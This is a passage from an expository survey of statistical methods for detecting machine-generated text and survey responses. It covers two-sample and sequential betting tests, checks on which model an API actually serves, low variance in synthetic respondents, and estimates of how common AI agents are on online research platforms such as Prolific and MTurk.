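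All of those models are now obsolete. Later work also found a more serious problem than instability. *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Song, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran Zhang and colleagues' test on new human texts, with other human texts as the reference. The test wrongly flagged 10% of texts from the collection that supplied the reference and 88% of human texts from a different question-and-answer collection. It was right that the second group differed from the reference, but the difference was between two sources of human writing.

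Song and colleagues replaced it with a relative test, which flags a text only if it is significantly closer to a machine reference than to a human one. This test flagged no human texts from either collection and caught all the machine texts, including GPT-4's. Without the trained kernel, it flagged 98% of the unfamiliar human texts. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2025) also uses two references, but compares patterns in how predictable and surprising words follow each other.

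A relative test is poorly suited to detecting a small amount of machine text in a human dataset. If a fraction α of the dataset is machine-written, its distance from the human reference is proportional to α and its distance from the machine reference is proportional to 1 − α. The dataset therefore stays closer to the human reference until half of it is machine-written.

### Watching a source one text at a time

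A moderator who suspects a social media account may not want to wait for a fixed number of posts before testing it. But acting on the first post a detector flags would be a mistake, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts will flag 63% of human accounts at least once within 100 posts. False positives also accumulate when a permutation test is repeated after every batch of posts.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, use an imaginary gambler who starts with $1. Before each new text, the gambler bets on how its detector score will compare with that of a random text from the human reference corpus. Wealth after text t is

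Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 − θₜgₜ)

where gₜ is the human text's score minus the new text's score, and θₜ is the stake. The stake depends only on earlier texts, and an update rule raises it in whichever direction has been paying off. If the source scores the same on average as the reference, the bets are fair, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The moderator can therefore check after every post, declare the source a machine when wealth reaches $20, and keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If the bets earned a steady 3% per text, that would take about 100 texts.

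Two human sources rarely have exactly the same average score, so Chen and Wang also allow a tolerance. The gambler profits only if the gap between the averages exceeds it.

They tested the method on 500 real articles about the 2024 Olympics and on fake versions by three Google models, with unrelated human news as the reference. When they supplied the right tolerance and the range of the scores, the method identified a machine source after about 100 texts on average with the best detector scores. When it had to estimate those values from the first few texts, it needed about 300 with most scores. The experiment stopped at 500 texts and counted undetected sources as 500, so the averages understate how many texts the difficult sources require. With most scores, the method detected PaLM 2 within 100 texts, but with some it often failed to detect the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro within 500.

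Modern detectors should need fewer texts, because the number needed depends on the gap between human and machine scores. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) applies the same kind of betting to watermarks, word by word, and doesn't need a human reference corpus.

### Checking which model a service runs

Two-sample tests work best when the analyst can generate a perfectly matched reference sample. Many companies sell access to language models hosted on the company's computers, where customers can't see whether the company has substituted a cheaper model or compressed the advertised one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the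 same token or character. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. The models can legitimately run at either of two levels of numerical precision, so the researchers rejected a service only if it differed from both.

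*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, rank-based test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

Results have since improved. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to answer differently. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 services, with no false alarms in 16 control comparisons. A provider can also substitute the model on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. The share of substituted requests plays the role of α, and small shares are again the hardest to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that small shares still save the provider money.

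Even with identical prompts, the same model can produce datasets that differ. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a provider's hidden instructions or settings can change the advertised model's answers enough to cause a false alarm.

### Ordinary reasons for two datasets to differ

Human reference data, such as 2021 product reviews used to test reviews from 2026, never perfectly match the data being tested. A change of topic, period or authors is enough to make a test reject the null hypothesis. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier test distinguished papers from different fields at a machine learning conference every time, for all five pairs of fields tested, although people had written all the papers. When both samples came from the same field, the test rejected the null hypothesis only 0.2% of the time.

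Detector scores have the same problem. In Chen and Wang's data, one score based on how unpredictable each next word is differed more between the two human news sources (0.077) than between human news and Gemini 1.5 Flash's articles (0.048). Their test also responds to a gap in either direction, so it could label a source as machine-generated because its prose looks less machine-like than the reference.

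The most direct control is a reference dataset with the same topics, kinds of author and format. Where these can't be matched in advance, a conditional two-sample test checks whether the two datasets have the same distribution of answers given characteristics such as age, topic or length. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) connects this to the simpler question of whether knowing which dataset an answer came from gives any further information about it once those characteristics are known. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists the comparison of model-generated and observed responses as an application.

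In simulations for *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022), even slightly narrowing the range of contexts made ordinary tests "wildly uncalibrated", while a version of MMD that adjusts for context kept the right false-alarm rate. But conditional tests can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

Running the same test on data from before language models shows how much human data changes by itself. If the test also finds a significant difference between 2017 and 2021, a low p-value for 2021 against 2025 is little evidence of machine-generated data. The analyst should then compare the sizes of the two differences, using equal time intervals because human data drifts further over longer periods. Differences between earlier periods can also be used to set the tolerance in a sequential test. Chen and Wang estimated their tolerance by splitting texts from one human source into random halves. This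 leaves out differences between sources, and the test then raised too many false alarms with some scores.

The number of earlier periods limits such comparisons. Data from 2012 onward gives six four-year gaps that end by 2021. Even without any unusual change, the 2021–2025 gap would have about a one in seven chance of being larger than all six, so the evidence has to come from how much larger it is.

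## Low variance and sameness in machine-generated answers

A person could have given any one of the machine-generated ratings in the earlier example (2, 3 and 4). They look suspicious only as a set, because they are closer together than the human ratings (1, 3 and 5). A two-sample test responds to any difference between two datasets, not just a difference in spread. Measuring spread directly is more specific to machine generation, because a change of topic or period will shift people's answers but is less likely to make them more alike.

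The clearest evidence that language models produce such sameness comes from synthetic respondents, which answer surveys in place of people. Market researchers and social scientists use them openly to try out questionnaires or get quick estimates of opinion, so nobody has to guess which answers came from a machine. ("Finding machine-generated answers in real survey samples" covers the covert kind.)

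### Measuring sameness

For answers on a numerical scale, the simplest measure is the variance ratio:

variance ratio = Var(machine answers) / Var(human answers)

A ratio of 1 means the two sets are equally spread out, and 0 means all the machine answers are identical. For the ratings above, it is 0.67/2.67 = 0.25. Some researchers instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of this ratio, here 0.5.

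Written answers first need an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity of all pairs of answers is then

mean similarity = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Maximum mean discrepancy uses the same kind of average for its within-set terms.

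An average can hide how the answers are grouped. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. The analyst puts the similarities between all n answers into an n-by-n table, divides it by n, and computes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These show how much of the variety lies along each of n independent directions, and they add up to 1. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

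The Vendi score of n answers equals n if the answers have nothing in common and 1 if they are all the same. A set of 100 answers made up of two unrelated texts, each repeated 50 times, has a mean pairwise similarity of about 0.49. Another set of 100 answers, in which every pair has a similarity of 0.49, has the same average, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first set and about 20 for the second.

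People who fill in a questionnaire answer many questions, and their answers to different questions can move together. To measure this, the analyst computes the correlation between every pair of questions and takes the eigenvalues of that table. The participation ratio, or effective dimension, is

effective dimension = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

The effective number of dimensions in the answers to K questions is K / (1 + (K − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between pairs of different questions. Stronger correlations therefore mean fewer dimensions. With 15 questions, the number is 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

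Both the Vendi score and the effective dimension depend on the size of the set, so the machine and human sets should be the same size. With only 100 respondents, for example, chance correlations would lower an effective dimension of 9.7 to about 8.9.

### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

In 2023, political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as 7,530 real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and rate its feelings toward social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied much less. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one had a standard deviation of 16.1 points in the synthetic data and 31.4 among the real participants, a variance ratio of about 0.26. Someone planning a new survey from the synthetic data would have concluded that 33 partisans were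 enough to detect a change in that gap since 2012, while the real data implied almost ten times as many.

That model is long obsolete. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, ran a closer comparison with newer models. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. The prompt listed 31 facts about the person: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions about attitudes on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change, each in a separate conversation. The real participant had answered the same questions.

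| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of answers (people = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that the persona leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share giving the most common answer | 29.8% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| Effective dimension (maximum 15) | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The variance ratio is below 1 on average, but Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. Low variance on any one question is therefore unreliable on its own as a sign of machine-generated answers.

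For each question, Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression that predicts answers from the 31 facts in a respondent's profile, then tested it on respondents they had left out. The facts explain about a fifth of the variance in people's answers. In the same units, they explain 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Among respondents with the same profile, synthetic ones therefore disagree less often than real people do.

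The models also differ clearly from people in effective dimension. The formula above gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 among the synthetic respondents. The models had no memory of their earlier answers, so the higher correlation can't come from staying consistent with them.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly restores little of the variety missing from its answers. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini every question three times for each of 1,000 personas, and about 70% of pairs of repeated answers were identical. The variance between repeats was 0.098, or 12% of the 0.808 variance in human answers that the personas don't explain. Even that 12% is random noise, whereas much of the human variation presumably reflects lasting differences between people.

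Some of the variation in human answers is noise, since people misread questions and change their minds. That could make people look less predictable than they are. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to account for the gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini.

### The typical answer in place of an individual one

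Suchecki and Florès explain these results by saying that the model gives the typical answer for a profile, while a person gives an individual one. They estimated the typical answer with the regression on human answers. Across the 15 questions, the correlation with this estimate was 0.59 for Gemini's answers, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's and 0.44 for the real participants'. The models' answers correlated less with those of the particular person behind each persona, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the regression.

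The models' answers to a question were also, on average, about half a human standard deviation too high or too low. "Quite interested" made up 89% of GPT-5-mini's answers on interest in politics, compared with 33% of people's. Almost none of the synthetic respondents said they were "not at all interested", compared with a fifth of the real ones. Before Suchecki and Florès removed these shifts, the synthetic answers were about as far from the typical human answer as real people's answers were. Afterward, GPT-5-mini's average squared distance from it was 46% smaller than people's, and Gemini's was 27% smaller.

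The models seem to rely on whichever fact in the persona is closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, a belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation in its answers that the persona explained. Among people it accounted for 14%, and country mattered most. Suchecki and Florès suggest that this lowers the effective dimension, because a few values drive the answers to many questions and make them correlated.

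In a further experiment, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential persona facts for each question. GPT-5-mini's answers became even more alike, and the share giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. A shorter persona may therefore make the sameness easier to detect, but a longer one doesn't necessarily remove it. They cite Florès's analysis, in which "digital twins" built from up to 500 of a person's own survey answers were no more accurate than twins built from demographics alone.

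Li (2025) found severe sameness in answers by GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models to questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration, and proposed that the models favor the most common response because they are optimized for accuracy. If 60% of a group supports a policy, "support" is the best guess for any one member, but guessing it for every member makes the group look unanimous when it isn't.

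Later stages of training may add to the effect. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier research in which training on human ratings reduced the variety of models' output, and a 2026 comparison in which models without such training more closely matched the distribution of Americans' survey answers. They tested only finished products, so they can't confirm this cause with their own data.

Sameness also depends on the task. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave three models 15 personas from different social classes and had them answer 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right as every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some mistakes, but its poorer personas did slightly better than its richer ones, the reverse of the pattern among real students. The personas did differ on questions about preferences, such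 as attitudes to risk and career priorities. A question with a right answer may therefore expose synthetic respondents better than a question of opinion, if it is hard enough that real people get it wrong.

### Answers squeezed toward the middle

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found much stronger narrowing in a wider audit. They used a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about organizational change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of those employees and had each model fill in the whole questionnaire once per profile.

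Across the 68 questions, a synthetic respondent's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a person's. The models picked the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. The median model's standard deviation between respondents was 0.55 times the human figure on performance questions and 0.47 times on engagement questions. These are variance ratios of about 0.30 and 0.22, far below the averages in the European data. The profiles may explain some of the difference, because they listed 11 facts such as job and age but no personal values, which gave the models less basis for varying their answers.

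Narrow answers distort researchers' analyses even when their averages are roughly right. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple regression on each model's synthetic respondents to predict people's performance from their attitudes and engagement. The same regression trained on real employees explained 28% of the variance in other employees' performance, but when trained on synthetic ones it did worse on average than predicting the same value for everyone.

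The same distortions make synthetic respondents easy to recognize. A simple classifier separated them from real employees with a median AUROC of 0.99, and 0.97 for the model that was hardest to detect. Each item it classified was a completed questionnaire, which is itself a set of 68 answers. A single answer of 3 out of 5 would have given the classifier almost no information.

### Sameness in written text

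Machine-generated answers to open-ended questions also contain fewer extremes. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compared model-written answers with human ones from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article about the research, adds that people used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' wording was consistently neutral and abstract. Such surveys are partly meant to capture unpleasant answers, so a set without any is suspicious even if every answer in it is reasonable.

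Liang and colleagues looked for sameness in the AI conference reviews whose machine-written share they had estimated. For each paper, they averaged the embeddings of all its reviews, then put the review closest to the average into a "convergent" group and the farthest one into a "divergent" group. They estimated the machine-written share of each group from its adjectives and found a higher share in the convergent group.

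This fits the idea that ChatGPT's reviews repeat the same few points, such as requests for more experiments. But it is only a correlation. A generic review written without any help by someone who skimmed the paper would also be close to the average, and its praise may contain some of the adjectives that ChatGPT uses often.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Sameness would be easier to find in data from many sources if models from different companies also gave similar answers. According to The Hechinger Report, Liwei Jiang and her collaborators gave more than 70 models the same open-ended prompts, including a request for a short poem about watching a sunset. They found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave similar answers, a pattern they called the *Artificial Hivemind* (2025).

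*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) disputes much of the original study's evidence. That study's main example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters, but several kinds of reanalysis contradicted this. The study had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and two poems about a sunset will resemble each other more than a poem and an essay on global warming do, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

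A detection method would need human answers to the same prompt as its baseline. The Lithuanian audit comes closer to having one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored the resemblance between two sets of answers from 0 to 1, based on the spread of the answers, their correlations and other properties. Pairs of models averaged 0.73, and the median model scored 0.71 against the real employees. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but they provide little evidence that models resemble each other much more than they resemble people.

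In the European data, Gemini and GPT-5-mini erred in the same direction on 12 of 15 questions. But on whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's average was 0.56 standard deviations below the human average and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 above it. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both would add (0.56 + 0.49)²/4, or about 0.28, to the average of their variance ratios. A set drawn from several models can therefore look as varied as a human one even if each model's answers vary little.

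### When sameness is missing or misleading

Researchers can remove much of the narrowness by changing how they elicit answers. Suchecki and Florès describe a method by Maier and colleagues, who had models reply in free text instead of picking a number, then placed each reply on the rating scale by comparing its embedding with those of reference statements. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, this reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as a repeat survey of people would. The distributions of ratings were also close to people's, with a similarity above 0.85 on a measure where 1 means identical. The variance ratio on a single question would be a weak test for such data. The effective dimension might still be too low, because the method doesn't stop a few facts about the persona from driving all the answers.

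Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured variety of models' open-ended responses. Prompting helped less in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, where models gave a narrow range of answers even when told to use the full scale. Neither an explicit instruction to avoid the bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap with human responses.

Statistical software can imitate human answers more closely than prompting did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated answers with a Gaussian copula, a procedure that draws random answers with the same frequencies and correlations as a real dataset. Their classifier did no better than guessing on these (AUROC 0.39). The copula was fitted to real employees' answers, so this kind of imitation requires human data. Still, a normal spread and a normal effective dimension don't prove that people answered, because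 low variance is typical of language models but not necessarily of other machine-generated data.

People's answers can also be uniform. Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues note in *A Comparison of Synthetic and Human Responses* that most open-ended survey questions draw short and fairly similar answers from people. The amount of human agreement on rating questions also varies. In the European survey, 44% of people chose the same answer when asked how worried they were about climate change, compared with 50% for GPT-5-mini. On the question of whether people are mostly helpful, the figures were 20% and 47%. An analyst who judged the climate answers by how varied people's answers usually are would wrongly suspect the human ones. The human answers used for comparison therefore have to come from the same question, and questions on which people disagree widely make the best test.

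Low variance is also a poor guide to sets that are only partly machine-made. If a share α of the answers comes from a model, the variance ratio of the whole set is

1 − α + αv + α(1 − α)d²

where v is the variance ratio of the model's answers alone and d is the gap between the model's average and the human one, in human standard deviations. The last term is there because a cluster of answers away from the human average spreads the whole set out. When asked whether most people try to be fair, GPT-5-mini had a v of 0.53 and a d of 1.06. If it supplied 10% of the answers, their variance would be about 5% *higher* than in a purely human set, and it would not fall below the human level until the model supplied about 58% of them. At smaller shares, the machine answers would appear as a bump at one point on the scale.

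## Finding machine-generated answers in real survey samples

When a language model answers for every respondent, the narrow range of its answers is fairly easy to see. Researchers who recruit people online face a harder problem, contamination, in which a sample that is supposed to be entirely human includes a few machine answers. These answers change the sample's total variance very little, as the formula for the variance of a mixed set shows.

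### Five percent of a sample

Suppose machines make up 5% of the respondents, and their answers have the same average as people's but half the variance. The variance of the whole sample is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 times the variance of people's answers, or 2.5% lower. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.20 points, the sample's will be about 1.185.

An analyst who knows the human variance exactly would need about 20,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting that fall in variance, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Ordinary polls have one or two thousand. The calculation assumes the answers follow a bell curve. If people spread their answers evenly over a five-point scale, about 7,000 respondents would be enough, and combining several questions would lower the number further. But the required sample grows with the inverse square of the share of machine-generated answers,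 so at 1% contamination the 20,000 becomes about half a million.

The human variance isn't known exactly. An analyst who estimates it from a second sample of equal size needs about 39,000 respondents in each sample. Even then, the same 2.5% fall could occur because people disagree slightly less about the issue than they did when the reference survey was taken.

Machines rarely have the same average answer as people, and a gap between the averages adds α(1 − α)d² to the variance, where d is the gap in human standard deviations. With 5% machines that have half the human variance, the gap changes the picture as follows:

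| Gap between averages (d) | Change in total variance | Respondents needed, using the variance | Respondents needed, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5% | about 20,000 | no shift to find |
| 0.5 | −1.3% | about 71,000 | about 9,900 |
| 0.7 | −0.2% | about 4 million | about 5,000 |
| 1 | +2.3% | about 25,000 | about 2,500 |
| 2 | +16.5% | about 500 | about 650 |

A moderate gap between machine and human answers makes the variance less useful, because the spread it adds cancels the narrowness of the machine answers. The models that answered the European Social Survey questions were off by about half a standard deviation on average, which is in this range. The added spread helps only when the machine answers cluster far from most people's, for instance at one end of the scale.

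For any smaller gap, the shift in the average is easier to detect than the change in variance. But researchers usually run a survey to learn that average, so they can't tell a shift caused by machines from a real finding, except on questions whose true average they know from another source.

### How many machine answers there are

How much these limits matter depends on how common machine answers are, and researchers disagree sharply about that. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) reported that an automated respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the simple questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless people. He also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each, and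 calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was leading.

Those numbers are between 0.6% and about 3% of a sample, far too few to detect from a single poll's variance. But the polls were nearly tied, so ordinary sampling error could also have changed the leader. Westwood calculated that putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents, or about 3% to 6% of a sample. The calculation shows how sensitive close polls are, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done this.

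Westwood's synthetic respondents were unusual as a group. They named 74.8% of American state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for typical people, and none of them agreed with two of the items on a scale measuring appetite for chaos. A researcher who looked at 300 of them together would probably notice. If they made up only 3% of a sample, they would barely change the sample's overall result on either measure.

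Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood conflates three cases. In the first, a person uses a chatbot for help with some answers. In the second, a person gives a survey link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a website, and lets it answer. In the third, agents hold their own accounts with a survey company and take part repeatedly without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second case but drew conclusions about the third, which is much harder to achieve because companies such as Prolific track each account's identity, devices and behavior over time. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, similarly separates full delegation from "partial mediation", in which a person consults a model.

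Rothschild and colleagues also object to the benchmarks. Westwood and a coauthor later published a rate of AI contamination in real surveys, and Rothschild and colleagues say the pair gave no sign of having first applied the quality controls that researchers routinely use. If they skipped those controls, the rate would be higher than most researchers would see in their final data. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

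Westwood has not released his code, which is understandable for a tool that fakes survey answers, but it means outsiders can't check the 99.8%. The main evidence on the other side has the same weakness. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and ran an automated check for AI agents. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 1% or less on every other platform. Prolific built the check, funded the study and employs two of the authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood told the site that nobody can verify the results because Prolific hasn't given outside researchers its tool.

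In a trial, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Even so, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the rates of 1% or less found in real samples could be entirely false alarms. Missed agents are a bigger uncertainty, because the trial used five agents, 25 times each, and an agent built to avoid detection might behave differently.

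As a group, the flagged respondents' answers also look like those of the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades, and not like those of language models. When Gordon's team had three chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The flagged respondents did badly on consistency, comprehension and honesty.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures from a different set of tests for AI agents. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed them, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. If the tests caught every agent and 2.4% were the right false-positive rate, correcting for detector errors would give a range of 4% to 40%. But people who rush through an online survey for money may fail more often than people who take it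 under supervision. If so, the corrected figures are still too high by an unknown amount.

### The same survey on two platforms

Rates of apparent AI use differ so much between survey platforms that an average across them would mean little. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk for repeatedly pasting in text from outside the survey or admitting to using AI. With such small groups, the Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

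Many of the MTurk respondents may not have been separate people. About 41% had closely related internet addresses, which suggests coordination, while none of the Prolific respondents did. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm which answers a model had written, and someone who claims to have used AI may be clicking at random.

The flagged open-ended answers had an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the others, which fits the sameness described in the previous section. This is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because the percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged respondents in the main comparison came from MTurk, making it nearly a comparison between platforms. One person running several MTurk accounts would also make the answers more alike.

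### What donated chat histories show

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat histories instead of detectors of machine text. They asked people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and who had already donated their chat histories, to share their Prolific records, which gave them 408 workers and 712,930 survey submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. When a ChatGPT conversation took place during a submission, a language model judged whether the chat had supplied or materially shaped an answer.

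Workers had AI help on 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the rate did not rise over the three years. About 68% of the workers used it at least once, but only 13.5% used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The top 5%, or 21 people, produced 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would fall to 0.40%. Based on these numbers, they had help on roughly 6% of their submissions, so any one survey would probably show nothing unusual about them.

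The 1% could be too high or too low. Sehgal and colleagues could not see the donors' use of other chatbots, which three quarters of them used more than once a month. But they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably seek help more often than other workers do. They checked the model's judgments against human ones on only 100 submissions, and agreement was good but not perfect. People who cheat a lot may also be less willing to donate their records, although those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed.

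Published figures differ partly because they count different things. In 2024, 34% of one Prolific sample told Zhang, Xu and Alvero that they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that estimates of prevalence also differ depending on whether they come from classifiers, behavioral clues or self-reports.

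| Estimate | What it counts | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Prolific participants who had used AI on open-ended questions | Self-report | Zhang, Xu and Alvero |
| 8% (Prolific), 84% (MTurk) | Respondents to one survey who seemed to use AI on at least one answer | Pasting and self-report | Xu and Malkin |
| 1% or less (nine platforms), 11% to 16% (MTurk) | Surveys that software seemed to complete | Automated check | Gordon and colleagues |
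| 6% to 41% | Participants who failed tests for AI agents | Test questions | *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* |
| 1.0% | Prolific submissions with help from ChatGPT | Donated chat histories | Sehgal and colleagues |

For someone analyzing a typical Prolific study, the share of submissions matters most, and 1% is reassuringly low, though the effect on results depends on the study. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as one would expect if a tenth of the participants were unaffected by the treatment. At 1%, the same effect would shrink only to 0.396.

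### Questions that people and models answer differently

If around 1% to 5% of answers are machine-generated, the variance of an ordinary rating question is almost useless for detecting them. A question that models answer in a distinctive way could work much better, for the same reason that a word like "delves" is better evidence of machine-generated text than "these".

Xu and Malkin's survey asked, "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Sixteen of the 46 flagged respondents chose a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153. The flagged respondents were also much more likely to describe the shape of a red ball as a sphere, while other people usually wrote "round" or "circle".

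If these rates, 35% for machines and 0.65% for people, held in another survey where machines supplied 5% of the answers, a sample of 300 respondents would contain about seven scientists, compared with about two in an all-human sample. An analyst who raised an alarm at five or more would catch the contaminated sample 83% of the time and wrongly flag an all-human sample about 5% of the time. A test using the variance of a rating question needed about 20,000 respondents to be as reliable.

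But one scientist in 153 answers is a poor estimate of how often people give that answer. The true rate could easily be 3%, in which case about nine of 300 people would name a scientist. The one-word formula would then give a machine share of about 7%, even though every answer came from a person. The guest the model names most often will also change with new versions, as the words it uses most do. A survey company using such a question would have to ask it of many verified people and regularly put it to current models.

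### Scoring one respondent's whole set of answers

A detector can also score a person's whole questionnaire at once, as the classifier in the Lithuanian audit did. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built such a detector, called SPABD, in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They took three surveys from before language models became common, including one of PhD students and one about mental health in the technology industry, and had AI agents imitate individual respondents across the whole questionnaire. When they ran ordinary detectors on each answer and averaged the scores, the detectors did little better than guessing on these imitations.

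SPABD looks at four features of a respondent's open-ended answers:

- the length of the shortest answer, since people sometimes write one or two words and agents seldom do
- how much the lengths vary, measured as their standard deviation divided by their average
- how close the answers are in meaning to the questions
- how many optional questions the respondent answered

The differences between agents and people can be large. In the mental health survey, agents typically answered 10 open-ended questions and people answered 2. In the sample of PhD students, the measure of variation in length was 0.67 for people and 0.33 for agents.

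The detector compares each respondent with a few people whose answers are known to be genuine, and five are enough. For each feature, it takes the median of those five and their typical distance from it (the median absolute deviation). The score is

score = max over the four features of ± (respondent's value − median) / typical distance

The sign is positive for features that tend to be higher in machine answers and negative for variation in length, which tends to be lower. If the typical distance for length variation were 0.15, a respondent with a value of 0.33 would score at least (0.67 − 0.33)/0.15 = 2.3. Because the score is the maximum across features, an agent that looks normal on three features can still get a high score from one very odd one.

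SPABD had a mean AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best existing detector. Wang and colleagues picked the best existing detector separately for each of the 12 test settings, which favors the older methods. Several of the settings involve deliberate disguise, which is discussed in "What paraphrasing and obfuscation do to aggregate estimates". SPABD is less accurate with fewer questions, and removing half of the open-ended ones lowered its AUROC to 0.655. It also requires genuine respondents from the same survey.

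An AUROC of 0.75 is too low to reject individual respondents safely. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of people, SPABD catches 15.5% of the agents, compared with 4.5% for the best existing detectors. If agents make up 5% of a sample, more than half of the flagged respondents will be people.

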